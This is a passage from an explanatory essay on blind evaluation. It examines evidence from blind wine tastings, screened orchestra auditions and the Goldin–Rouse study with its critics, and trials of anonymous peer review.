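In 2012 Ashenfelter and Quandt helped stage a sequel at Princeton, with wines from New Jersey in place of California. Nine judges from France, Belgium and the United States tasted twenty wines blind. *The Judgment of Princeton and other articles* reports that French wines came first among both the whites and the reds, with Mouton-Rothschild the top red, but that the French and New Jersey wines were on average statistically indistinguishable. The New Jersey wines cost about 5 per cent as much as the French ones. According to *The Judgment of Princeton* (2012), Quandt's analysis found that only one of the twenty wines did better than the others by more than chance would explain.

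The Princeton result does not prove that the wines were equally good. If nine judges disagreed as much as those in Paris did about Stag's Leap and Mouton-Rothschild, two wines would have to differ by about 1.6 points out of 20 to reach twice the standard error of the difference. A buyer could reasonably care about a smaller difference. But if wines that cost twenty times as much were obviously better, nine experts should have noticed.

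The organisers of the Princeton sequel belong to a group that has held 244 blind tastings over almost forty years. Its eight members each rank eight wines without ties and don't discuss them until everyone has finished, so they can't copy one another. Malkiel, a member, found little agreement among their rankings. The members may be unable to tell the wines apart, or each may have a stable preference that the others don't share. A single tasting of each wine isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

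Pouring the same wine more than once can show how consistent a judge is. At the California State Fair between 2005 and 2008, the Californian winemaker Robert Hodgson hid three glasses from the same bottle in a series of about thirty wines. Only around one judge in ten scored all three glasses within the same class of medal, and another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which fits the unanimous verdict on the David Bruce chardonnay. In a 2022 review of such tests, Jeffrey Bodington found that judges' scores for the same wines agree to some extent on average, but that about 10 per cent of judges give scores indistinguishable from random numbers.

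Hodgson also compared results across thirteen American competitions. Of the wines entered in more than three of them, 47 per cent won a gold medal somewhere, but 84 per cent of those gold-medal wines won nothing in another competition. De Nicolò and Dubois attribute such uncertainty partly to differences in standards between competitions, and partly to which jury a wine gets and how the competition combines its scores. Blind tasting does not correct any of these sources of error.

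### The same wine at two prices

None of these tastings measured how much a label changes a judge's opinion, because nobody scored the same wines with the labels showing. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues came closer in 2008 by keeping the wine the same and changing its stated price. Twenty volunteers sipped what they believed were five different cabernets while in a brain scanner. There were only three, two of which were served at two prices. A $5 wine was also presented as a $45 wine, and a $90 wine was also presented as a $10 wine.

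The volunteers reported more pleasure from the same wine when they thought it cost more. The scanner also recorded more activity in a brain region that earlier studies had linked to pleasant experiences. When the volunteers later tasted the wines without prices, the difference disappeared.

This resembles Sherif's experiment with Stevenson's prose, but the scans suggest that the volunteers were not merely saying what they thought a person of taste should say. They may have enjoyed the wine more when they thought it was expensive. The evidence is limited because there were only twenty volunteers and activity in one brain region is an indirect measure of pleasure. If they did enjoy it more, they were right about their own enjoyment but would have been wrong to attribute the difference to the wine itself.

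Drinkers who don't know the price seem to get little extra pleasure from expensive wine. Robin Goldstein and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 blind ratings in 2008 and found that people without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. People with training did not share this preference and may have liked the expensive wines a little more.

### France against California

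The Paris result is strong evidence against the belief that French superiority was obvious from the taste. If it had been, the French experts should have placed the best Bordeaux clearly above anything from California. Instead, seven of the nine put Stag's Leap among their top three reds, counting ties, and Kahn gave it sole first place. This evidence holds whether the wines are compared by points or by ranks, because the belief is wrong even if Stag's Leap was only as good as its French rivals.

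But the tasting did not show that Californian reds were better than French ones. The four Bordeaux averaged 13.1 points and the six Californian reds 10.5. Eight of the nine judges gave the French reds a higher average, and the exception was Tari, who made Bordeaux himself. With six of the ten wines, California would have had a 60 per cent chance of coming first even if all the wines had been equally good and the order pure luck. Spurrier also did not choose the wines at random, so even the averages apply only to these ten bottles.

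Frank Prial of the New York Times warned readers at the time against treating the result as definitive. He thought it unfair to compare Stag's Leap, which matured early, with a Mouton-Rothschild that might need another twenty years. Later tasters could test his objection by opening the same wines after the wines had aged further. The last two columns of the table give each wine's position.

| Blind tasting of the 1976 reds | Winner | Stag's Leap | Haut-Brion |
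|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1976 | Stag's Leap | 1 | 3 |
| San Francisco, 1978 | Stag's Leap | 1 | 6 |
| French Culinary Institute, 1986 | Clos du Val | 6 | 9 |
| Wine Spectator, 1986 | Heitz | 4 | 10 |
| London and Napa, 2006 | Ridge | 2 | 8 |
| San Francisco, 2026 | Heitz | 7 | 8 |

A Californian wine won every later tasting, although Prial had expected the French wines to do better with age. Four different Californian wines won, including Heitz, which had finished second from last in Paris. Haut-Brion, the Borda winner of 1976, never again finished above sixth.

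These were not exact repeats, since the wines and juries had changed, and most of the later tastings took place in the United States. Even on the same day in 2006, the London and Napa panels differed in some of their assessments. *Judgment of Paris re-run* explains that the tasters in 2006 judged the old reds completely blind, but for some of the younger wines they knew which were French and which were Californian. *Judgment of Paris Revisited* (2026) treats the latest win for Heitz as confirmation that American wines can match the best of France, which is a safer conclusion than any ranking of the bottles.

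Gergaud and colleagues examined whether Stag's Leap also led in other vintages. They collected critics' ratings of the same ten wines for vintages from 1968 to 2021. Stag's Leap scored above the Californian average in only one of 27 vintages. When they compared each wine with the average for its region and year, Haut-Brion came first and Stag's Leap came eighth. They concluded that the Paris judges had either overrated the 1973 Stag's Leap or happened to taste an exceptional vintage.

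Their comparison is better evidence about the estates than about the bottles Spurrier opened. As they point out, Stag's Leap may have slipped relative to its neighbours without getting any worse, because excellent new wineries opened in Napa. Critics also don't always taste blind, so Haut-Brion's fame may have raised some of its ratings.

In 2022 a buyer paid $12,300 for a bottle of the 1973 Stag's Leap, three times the previous record for that wine. Much of that price is probably due to the 1976 result, which made the wine's label famous.

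## Did screens help women win orchestra jobs?

Screens probably helped women in some auditions, but the study people usually cite as proof is much weaker than its reputation suggests. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, used decades of audition records from American orchestras to test whether juries chose differently when they couldn't see the player. Some of the musicians had auditioned both behind a screen and in full view, so the study could compare the same person's results under both conditions.

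Until about 1980, women held no more than 12 per cent of the places in any of the five highest-ranked American orchestras. Before 1970 about one new player in ten was a woman, and by the 1990s about one in three was. Some conductors had said openly that women played less well. But screens were only one of several changes in those years. Orchestras also began to advertise their vacancies widely, players joined the audition committees, and conductors lost much of their power to hire whomever they liked. Music schools were also producing more female graduates.

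### How a screened audition works

Candidates send a résumé and often a tape, and some orchestras turn people away at this stage. The rest play short excerpts, most of which they know in advance, in a preliminary round, often a semifinal, and a final. In a blind round, a heavy cloth or large room divider hides the player from the jury. The personnel manager gives each candidate a number, and the jury learns no names until after the last blind round. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps that might reveal the player's sex. Without a carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes while he makes the footsteps himself.

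Musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that jurors could rarely identify a player behind the screen and were usually wrong when they guessed. Nobody tested this, but a few minutes of assigned music offers fewer clues to the player's identity than a whole scholarly paper offers to its author's.

Few of these auditions were blind from start to finish. In the records of eight orchestras, juries used a screen in 84 per cent of 307 preliminary rounds and 78 per cent of 114 semifinals, but in only 17 per cent of 167 finals. The conductor usually joined the jury for the final, so the most powerful judge normally saw the players. Boston introduced screens in 1952, and most other major orchestras followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Cleveland still had no blind round in 2000, though *Enough Already With The Audition Nonsense!* (McManus 2007) mentions its decision to adopt one.

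### Two comparisons, opposite answers

The audition records cover 7,065 people and run from the late 1950s to 1995. Goldin and Rouse counted each musician's appearance in each round as one "person-round", for a total of 14,121.

Taken at face value, the difference between women's and men's success rates suggests that screens hurt women. In completely blind auditions, women were 2.2 percentage points less likely than men to win the job. In all other auditions, they were 0.6 points more likely. Women also did worse relative to men behind a screen in each separate round. In semifinals, for instance, their success rate was 5.9 points lower than men's with a screen and 7.1 points higher without one.

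Goldin and Rouse thought that screens had changed who auditioned. If women expected a fairer hearing, weaker players who would otherwise have stayed at home might have auditioned, lowering the average standard of the women behind screens below that of the women in view. This is plausible, but they conceded in a footnote that they could not show it. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, nevertheless credit them with establishing that screens drew more women. Women made up 39 per cent of the candidates in completely blind auditions and 36 per cent in the others, a small difference.

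All the completely blind auditions in the raw figures took place after 1979, and women's disadvantage in them comes entirely from the 1980s. In that decade, women trailed men by 3.9 points in completely blind auditions and led by 1.0 in the others. In the 1990s, they trailed by 0.1 points in completely blind auditions and by 0.3 in the others. If screens did lasting harm to women's chances, the disadvantage ought to have appeared in both decades.

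To keep ability constant, Goldin and Rouse compared how the same musicians did in auditions with and without a screen. In most rounds, the women in this group did better behind the screen. Comparing all the candidates in the same records gives the opposite result. Comparing musicians with themselves is better in principle because it removes lasting differences in talent, but it leaves far fewer people to compare.

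### Where the "50 per cent" comes from

The study's most famous claim is that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through "certain preliminary rounds" by 50 per cent. This claim appears to be based on the following figures, which cover preliminary rounds in auditions without a semifinal.

| Musicians who auditioned both ways | Advanced from behind a screen | Advanced when in view | Difference |
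|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.6% of 112 person-rounds | 19.3% of 93 person-rounds | +9.3 points |
| Men | 20.2% of 247 person-rounds | 22.5% of 187 person-rounds | −2.3 points |

Women advanced in 28.6 per cent of performances behind a screen (32 times) and 19.3 per cent in view (18 times), a relative increase of roughly 50 per cent. If five of those 32 had failed, the increase would have been 25 per cent. If each performance counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gap of 9.3 points is not far outside what chance could produce.

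All the unscreened preliminaries in this comparison also came from a single orchestra. Its jury may have been unusually hard on women, or it may have attracted different competitors. In either case, we could learn little from the comparison about the effect of screens elsewhere.

The study's other headline claim, that a screen made a woman several times more likely to win a final, rests on even less evidence, because the comparison includes only eight wins. Among musicians who had played finals both with and without a screen, women won 4 of 17 behind a screen and 2 of 23 in view, while men won none of 12 behind a screen and 2 of 15 in view.

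### The estimates and their errors

Goldin and Rouse estimated how much the screen changed women's chances beyond any change in men's. In the preliminaries in the table above, women's success rate was 9.3 points higher with the screen and men's was 2.3 points lower, a difference of 11.6 points. They then adjusted for the year, the number of earlier auditions, the size of the round and other factors. The last column below counts the person-rounds from musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen, since only their results reveal its effect.

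| Stage | Effect of the screen on women relative to men (points) | Standard error | Person-rounds played by people heard both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 | 639 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | −2.5 | 25.1 | 55 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | 223 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 | 67 |
| Hired, all auditions | +0.6 | 1.3 | 911 |

None of these effects is twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Goldin and Rouse called the gains in preliminaries and finals statistically significant, but they are significant only at the looser 10 percent level, where one test in ten finds an effect when none exists. The loss in semifinals is also significant at that level.

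They suggested that juries were practising a mild form of affirmative action in the semifinals, advancing women when jurors could see them and were confident of their quality. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. A jury that wanted more women could also have favoured them in an unscreened final, but the estimate for finals suggests that women did better with a screen.

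Goldin and Rouse also examined three orchestras that had introduced or dropped screens, comparing the same musicians auditioning for the same orchestra under both systems. This addresses the concern about one unusual orchestra. The benefit to women shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.9, which is not statistically significant. Without the same-person comparison, the estimate for these orchestras was −6.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2, which is significant. The case for screens therefore depends heavily on the same-person comparison and on the unproven idea that weaker female candidates had joined the pool.

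The estimated effect of screens on a woman's chance of being hired was 0.6 percentage points, with a range of −2.0 to +3.2 at two standard errors either side. Fewer than 3 per cent of candidates won a job, so the data are compatible with screens more than doubling a woman's chances or removing most of them.

Goldin and Rouse also looked at the 1,128 musicians who joined eleven orchestras between 1970 and 1996. Screens seemed to raise the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points. Women's share of new players had risen by about 25 points, so they attributed 30 per cent of the rise to screens. The 7.5-point estimate wasn't statistically significant either, since the coefficient behind it was 0.238 with a standard error of 0.183.

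Goldin and Rouse reached a similar share, about a third, from the audition records. If 30 people compete for each job, six of them women, and women win a tenth of the jobs, each woman has a 1.7 per cent chance. If nine are women and they win 35 per cent, each has a 3.9 per cent chance. They credited the screen with 1 point of that 2.2-point increase, using a version of their hiring estimate without the full adjustments. The adjusted figure of 0.6 points would bring the screen's share of the rise in women's hiring below a fifth, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

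### The backlash of 2019

For almost twenty years, hardly anyone publicly criticized the study. Then the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that the raw table showed women doing worse behind screens, and that the same-person samples were too small to support any conclusion. He found one result in the main table with a p-value below 0.05, the conventional limit for significance. That p-value was 0.042, but because the table contained at least eight tests, he multiplied it by eight and got about 0.33, far above the limit.

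That p-value came from testing whether women did better in finals behind a screen, while the 33.1-point estimate in the table above is how much more they gained than men. The p-value for that estimate is about 0.07 even without his correction, so his objection holds either way. He went too far only in treating the raw gap as some evidence that men benefit, because that gap mixes different candidates, orchestras and decades.

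Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, took up the criticism. He could not work out where the 50 per cent came from and, according to Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*, objected to making much of estimates with such large standard errors. He didn't blame Goldin and Rouse, because he considered 2000 "the stone age in our understanding of statistical errors". His objection applies most strongly to the finals, where the standard error is 18 points. With an error that large, only a very large effect will look impressive, so the effects that get noticed are likely to be exaggerated.

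Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute brought the dispute to a wider audience in the Wall Street Journal. Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) quotes her complaint that readers had remembered the 50 per cent figure and overlooked the warnings about small samples and contradictory results.

Goldin replied, in an interview for The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), that the figure covered only people who had applied to both kinds of audition, and only certain stages. This is consistent with the 28.6 and 19.3 per cent above. Faye Flam, who wrote the article, agreed that Gelman's complaint was fair but said noisy data don't prove that there was no effect or no discrimination. She also cited a study of programmers in which reviewers accepted women's code more often than men's when they didn't know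 the coder's sex, and less often when they did. That study makes a bias against women in orchestras more believable, but it doesn't show how large the bias was.

Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives*, by a blogger who had noticed the problems in 2017, defended Goldin and Rouse from the charge that their study had been discredited. Nobody had found fraud or failed to replicate it, and the abstract included a warning about large standard errors and one persistent effect in the opposite direction. The blogger blamed the press release for spreading the 50 per cent figure, and Princeton University's *Blind orchestra auditions better for women, study finds* did announce it without its uncertainty. But Goldin and Rouse were partly to blame, because the abstract of their 1997 working paper had led with the 50 per cent and the severalfold gain, and the published article repeated both in its last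 paragraph. Rouse was more careful when she spoke to Koike (2000) for *Well worth conducting a study on orchestral bias*, saying they had found "some evidence" that screens helped women advance.

### Trombonists and flautists

The best newer evidence comes from France. For their 2024 working paper, *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues gathered the records of 322 competitions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They asked whether the effect of a screen depends on the instrument, since women are common among French flautists and violinists but rare among trombonists and tuba players.

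They set aside first rounds, where juries quickly dismiss weak candidates, and any round that followed an unscreened one, because a biased jury might already have shaped the field. They also kept only one performance per musician. This left 1,339 of the original 12,521 performances. The table below, calculated from their published coefficients, compares women's odds of passing a round with men's. (Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so 1 means that the sexes do equally well.)

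| Women's share of players of the instrument | Women's odds relative to men's, behind a screen | Women's odds relative to men's, in view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Juries who could see the players favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument, while the minority sex did better behind a screen. This difference was significant at the 1 per cent level, which is much stronger evidence than the American study gives for any benefit to women. Parodi and colleagues suggest that girls who take up the trombone are so discouraged that only the very good ones persist, and that the same would be true of boys who play the flute. Juries who can see the players overlook this advantage in skill.

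On this evidence, a screen helps whoever looks out of place on an instrument, which is sometimes a man, rather than women as such. The average effect across all instruments could therefore be close to zero even if juries were strongly biased on many of them. In the American orchestras that Goldin and Rouse studied, the average share of women was only about 18 per cent, so screens should on balance have helped women there if American juries shared the prejudices of the later French ones. Even though it depends on that assumption, this is a better reason to believe in the benefit than the 50 per cent figure.

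The French study also has weaknesses. Orchestras did not assign screens at random, and Parodi and colleagues did not compare the same musician's results with and without a screen. They assumed that musicians don't choose auditions based on whether there is a screen, reasoning that jobs are so scarce that musicians enter every competition they can. Yet two-thirds of the people in their data entered only one. Some of them may have competed at orchestras outside the sample, but a woman trombonist, for example, may also avoid auditions without a screen.

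### When anonymity hurts the group it should help

Employers have tried something similar by removing names from job applications, which has sometimes backfired. In 2017 a team in the Australian government gave more than 2,000 public-service managers randomly assigned résumés, some of which disguised the applicant's sex. According to Sommers, the team expected anonymity to help women but found that it made managers less likely to shortlist them. Many senior managers apparently knew about past discrimination and were already giving women a small advantage, which they couldn't do when the applicant's sex was hidden.

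*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a similarly surprising result for ethnic minorities in France. The public employment service randomly assigned firms to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés without names. Firms that received the anonymous ones were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The firms had volunteered for the trial, so they may already have been unusually willing to consider such candidates. Recruiters may also have been more willing to overlook a poor work history when they could see that the applicant came from a disadvantaged group.

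By contrast, Fang and O’Flaherty cite a Canadian experiment with fictitious résumés in which large employers were 20 per cent less likely to seek an interview with applicants who had Asian-sounding names, and small employers were 40 per cent less likely. Removing the names would presumably have helped such applicants.

These results are consistent with one another. Anonymity stops judges from acting on a preference about the applicant, so who gains depends on whom the judges would have favoured. The Australian managers seem to have deliberately favoured women, as Goldin and Rouse suspected semifinal juries of doing. To know whether anonymity will help a particular group, an organisation first has to find out how its own staff treat that group.

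A screened audition has an advantage over an anonymous résumé because the jury hears the candidate do a large part of the job. A résumé reflects the opportunities a person has had, which discrimination may already have affected. Removing the name doesn't undo those effects, and it hides a clue that could help an employer take them into account.

### Should orchestras take the screen down?

In July 2020 Anthony Tommasini, chief classical music critic of the New York Times, called for an end to blind auditions because he said they hindered racial diversity. New Music USA's *Eyes Wide Shut* quotes his demand that auditions "should take into account race, gender and other factors". In an extract in Lebrecht (2020), *Why auditions fail (and the NY Times is so wrong)*, he argued that a century of professional training had left remarkably little difference between the best players. If several finalists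 could do the job superbly, an orchestra would lose little by choosing the one who made it more representative of its city, but it can't do that without knowing who they are. Some musicians already disliked screens for other reasons. The conductor Marin Alsop had called the process "fundamentally flawed" in 2007.

Many players were appalled. Nicholas Finch, principal cellist of the Louisville Orchestra, has played behind the screen and led juries in front of it. In The Violin Channel's *Cellist Nicholas Finch Discusses Blind Auditions*, he warned of what conductors and colleagues had done when there was no screen. He wrote that the Metropolitan Opera Orchestra's first screened audition produced four female winners, over the objections of some of the men, and that the Vienna Philharmonic tried screens and gave them up after a Japanese man won. Finch called the evidence "incontrovertible",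 which is too strong given the estimates above, but his stories show why players who expect prejudice might want a screen regardless of the statistics.

Tommasini's argument about equally good finalists also weakens his case. If the finalists' playing barely differs, the jury will decide on whatever else it sees. A jury free to favour an under-represented player is also free to favour the conductor's former student, which orchestras adopted screens partly to prevent. An open preference with published rules would be less vulnerable to such favouritism than removing the screen and trusting the jury.

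The data on race are limited. Goldin and Rouse could identify the sex of most candidates but not their race. Fang and O'Flaherty used surnames to count Asian players in eight of the same orchestras, and found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens, after allowing for the year and the orchestra. The average number of Asian players at any time rose by only about half a person, because vacancies are rare and few Asians had held places before. Without audition records, Fang and O'Flaherty couldn't tell how much of the increase came from fairer juries and how much from more Asian musicians applying. They also treated each orchestra's years as separate observations, although membership hardly changes from year to year, so the estimate for membership is probably less certain than it looks.

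Still, their result counts against the idea that screens hinder every racial minority. They did not study Black or Latino musicians, so it can't settle the question for those groups. A screen can stop a jury from rejecting a Black cellist for being Black, but it doesn't help one who couldn't afford lessons or travel to the audition. If few Black and Latino musicians reach the preliminary round, the orchestra will stay mostly white even with a fair jury. Tommasini's opponents could accept this and still prefer to focus on paying for training and travel.

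Earl Madison, a Black cellist, sued the New York Philharmonic in 1968 to demand a screen, arguing that its auditions discriminated because the jury could see the players. Goldin and Rouse report that the orchestra was cleared of discrimination in filling permanent posts but found to have discriminated in hiring substitutes.

ArtsJournal's *Stop Blind Auditions For Orchestras* (2020) summarises a third position, held by the critic Jeremy Reynolds, who thought that auditions weren't really blind and should become more so. For example, the Metropolitan Opera's orchestra received 208 résumés for an audition in 2014, but only 67 people played in the preliminary round, 15 in the semifinal and two in the final. About two-thirds of the applicants had dropped out or failed before a jury heard them live, at a stage when the orchestra could read their names, schools and previous jobs.

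Blinding that first stage would be fairly easy if every applicant sent a recording under a number. The last stage is harder to blind, because many orchestras ask the winner to play with them for a trial period before they confirm the job. They need someone who can blend with a section as well as play excerpts alone, and they can't judge blending through a screen. Colleagues who dislike the newcomer for reasons other than their playing can therefore still object.

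## Does hiding authors' names improve peer review?

Hiding authors' names reduces famous authors' advantage with reviewers, but there is much less evidence that it helps reviewers choose better papers. Peer review is a good place to test these claims because an editor can send the same manuscript to some reviewers with the authors' names and to others without them, while an orchestra can't hear the same performance both with and without a screen.

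### Old papers under new names

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published an experiment that resembled Lessing's hoax. They took twelve articles that psychologists at prestigious American departments had published within the previous three years, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. Editors or reviewers recognised three of them. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, and reviewers often complained of serious flaws in the methods.

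Peters and Ceci, like Lessing, had no comparison, because they didn't resubmit any articles under the original names. We therefore can't tell from their result whether those names were why the journals had first accepted the articles. The journals normally rejected about 80 per cent of submissions. If they had decided at random at that rate, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of eight or more rejections out of nine. The result may show only that reviewers disagree a great deal, so that an article one pair of reviewers liked can easily fail with the next pair.

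The economist Rebecca Blank compared reviews with and without authors' names in a trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991. The journal sent a random half of its incoming papers to reviewers without the names. Papers from the twenty highest-ranked institutions kept most of their advantage when the names were hidden. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, calculates from Blank's figures that their acceptance rate was 13.5 percentage points above the rest when reviewers saw the names, and 11.5 points above when they didn't.

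Institutions just below the top lost most from anonymity. Their acceptance rate was 20.9 per cent when reviewers saw authors' names and 13.4 per cent when they didn't, while the rate for the highest-ranked institutions barely changed. Papers from the highest-ranked institutions may have been good enough to succeed anonymously, or reviewers may have recognised whose work they were reading.

In Blank's trial, the two groups of reviewers read different papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, improved on this by assigning every submission to a computer science conference to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper by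 a famous author had a 25 per cent chance of a favourable anonymous review, showing the name would raise that to about 35 per cent.

However, reviewers at this conference could bid for the papers they wanted to read. Uchida points out that the same paper could therefore get different kinds of reviewer in the two groups. Someone who bids for a famous author's paper may already admire the author's work, so part of the effect may come from who reviewed the paper rather than how a given reviewer reacted to the name.

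### A Nobel laureate and an unknown co-author

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran one of these experiments in *Nobel and novice*. Vernon Smith, winner of the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The two authors had kept the paper off the internet so reviewers couldn't look it up.

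The name made a difference even at the invitation stage. Among researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody, and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

People who agree to review a laureate's paper may differ from people who agree to review a stranger's. To avoid this problem, Huber and colleagues based their main comparison on 313 reviewers who had all accepted an invitation that named no author and who saw an author's name, if at all, only when they opened the manuscript.

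| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Smith's name cut the share of rejections by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. All three groups differed by more than chance would explain. The first review mattered to authors because this journal had eventually published 93 per cent of the papers it invited them to revise afterwards.

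Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the manuscript, and gave it higher marks on all six when they saw Smith's name. One question was whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A reviewer may have some reason to trust a laureate on points that are hard to check, but all the reviewers saw the same tables and could judge them directly.

The disadvantage for Inoua is less certain in ordinary reviewing, where the invitation often names the author. Reviewers who agreed to read the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. Perhaps people who are harsh on unknown authors tend to decline to review their papers. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, Smith's advantage remained, but the paper did only somewhat better with no name than with Inoua's, and that difference was no longer statistically significant.

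The experiment also used only one paper, whose two authors differed extremely in fame. Inoua's name may have suggested his ethnicity as well as his obscurity, and the design can't separate the two effects. More importantly, nobody knows what verdict the paper deserved, so the experiment shows that the name changed the verdict, but not whether reviewers who saw Smith's name were too kind or those who saw no name were too harsh.

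An earlier experiment in orthopaedics came closer to answering that question. The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016) describes how researchers invented a manuscript, attributed it to two eminent surgeons and collected 119 reviews through the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. Of the reviewers who saw the surgeons' names, 87 per cent recommended acceptance, compared with 68 per cent of those who didn't. The researchers had planted several errors in the manuscript, and both groups found about the same number.

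Names can matter outside journals too. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) describes a study by Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Proposals there sometimes appeared with "et al." in place of some authors' names. A proposal's chance of publication fell more when this hid an eminent author than when it hid an obscure one. Simcoe and Waguespack attributed up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between eminent and obscure authors to the visibility of their names.

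### How often do reviewers guess the author?

Anonymous review is less effective when reviewers can tell who wrote the paper. Hilda Bastian, who studies peer review, collects some figures on this in PLOS's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. In a 1998 trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, 42 per cent of reviewers correctly identified the authors. In a recent trial at *Functional Ecology*, 53 per cent of reviewers who weren't given names guessed whose work they were reading. Ecologists are easy to recognise because many of them spend years studying one species or one place.

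If reviewers recognise 42 per cent of authors and treat the rest fairly, hiding names can remove at most 58 per cent of a bias that affects all authors equally. In practice it may remove less, because reviewers have read more work by famous authors, who benefit most from their names, and can recognise them more easily.

How often reviewers can identify anonymous authors varies between fields. Uchida studied a computational neuroscience conference and found that most of the reviewers' guesses about authors were wrong. Guessing was optional, though, so the accuracy of reviewers as a whole is unknown.

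Preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them, have made anonymity harder to protect because a reviewer can find the authors' names by searching for the title. Huber and colleagues considered whether little-known authors should retitle a paper and rewrite its abstract before submitting it to a journal with anonymous review. These changes might keep a casual search from revealing the names, but they wouldn't fool a reviewer who had already read the preprint.

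In Uchida's study, reviewers could find about one in six submissions online. Excluding those submissions hardly changed the results, and neither did excluding reviews by people who had guessed the author correctly. Preprints evidently didn't undo anonymity at that conference, but they might in a field where almost every paper appears online first.

Even without a preprint, someone has to remove identifying clues from the manuscript, which is slow. Smirnova and colleagues cite a team that spent two to eight hours anonymising each grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, and another two to four hours checking it. IOP Publishing, which runs journals in the physical sciences, found that about half the manuscripts sent to its journals with compulsory anonymity still contained identifying details. It estimated that full enforcement would take editors 1,878 hours a year. The American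 Economic Association, whose journal had hosted Blank's trial, abandoned anonymous review in 2011 partly because of the administrative cost.

### What happened when journals tried it

For three years, Charles Fox and two colleagues randomly chose which of *Functional Ecology*'s ordinary submissions reviewers would see without the authors' names. The trial covered 1,432 manuscripts, more than the combined total of nine earlier randomised trials. Authors from highly developed or English-speaking countries had an advantage, which the researchers treated as a sign of prestige. Hiding the names substantially reduced that advantage.

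Bastian agrees that anonymity seemed to reduce the bias in this first round of review, but she is less confident about the evidence and unsure how large the effect was. All three researchers were editors of the journal that published the results. She couldn't find an analysis plan written in advance. The researchers had planned a two-year trial and didn't explain why it lasted three.

She also objects to how they counted success. Their main analyses combined papers that the journal invited authors to revise with papers it rejected but would consider again in a new version. The journal eventually publishes nearly all of the first group but only "many" of the second. One of the results on prestige was statistically significant only when the two groups were combined. The trial also stopped at the editor's decision after the first round, so it can't show how many more papers by less advantaged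 authors the journal finally published.

Editors, who still knew the names, may have restored some of the bias. They were more likely to send a paper out for review if its authors came from an advantaged country. Bastian also noticed that papers with high scores from reviewers who couldn't see the names were more likely to get a full invitation to revise than papers with equally high scores from reviewers who could. Editors may have trusted the blind reviewers' scores more, though she warns that a large dataset will contain some such patterns by chance.

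Most of the earlier trials were at medical journals and found no effect. Meta-analyses that included the three largest found that hiding names had no effect on review quality or rejection rates, but their estimates were very uncertain. Medicine may differ from ecology, or the older trials may have missed an effect because so many reviewers recognised the authors. Only one of the ten trials covered more than one journal, and it found that some journals hid authors' identities much more successfully than others.

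Between November 2020 and December 2021, IOP Publishing began encouraging authors to remove their names, without checking whether they did. Smirnova and colleagues examined 156,015 submissions to its 57 journals. Because the journals adopted the policy at different times, the researchers could compare the change at journals that had just adopted it with the change over the same months at journals that had not.

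| Earlier citations of the first author | Change in positive reviews | Change in acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4% | +5.6% |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8% | −4.6% |
| More than 100 | −1.0% (not significant) | −2.2% (not significant) |

Authors in the middle lost most clearly, like authors at near-top institutions in Blank's trial. The most cited authors may have lost less because they were easier to recognise, or because only 19 per cent of them removed their names.

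In theory, voluntary anonymity could undermine itself. If famous authors keep their names on, reviewers will assume that an anonymous author is obscure. Moderately successful authors then have a reason to show their names too, and eventually only the least known will remain anonymous. This had not happened at IOP by early 2022, but authors might become more strategic after a few years of experience.

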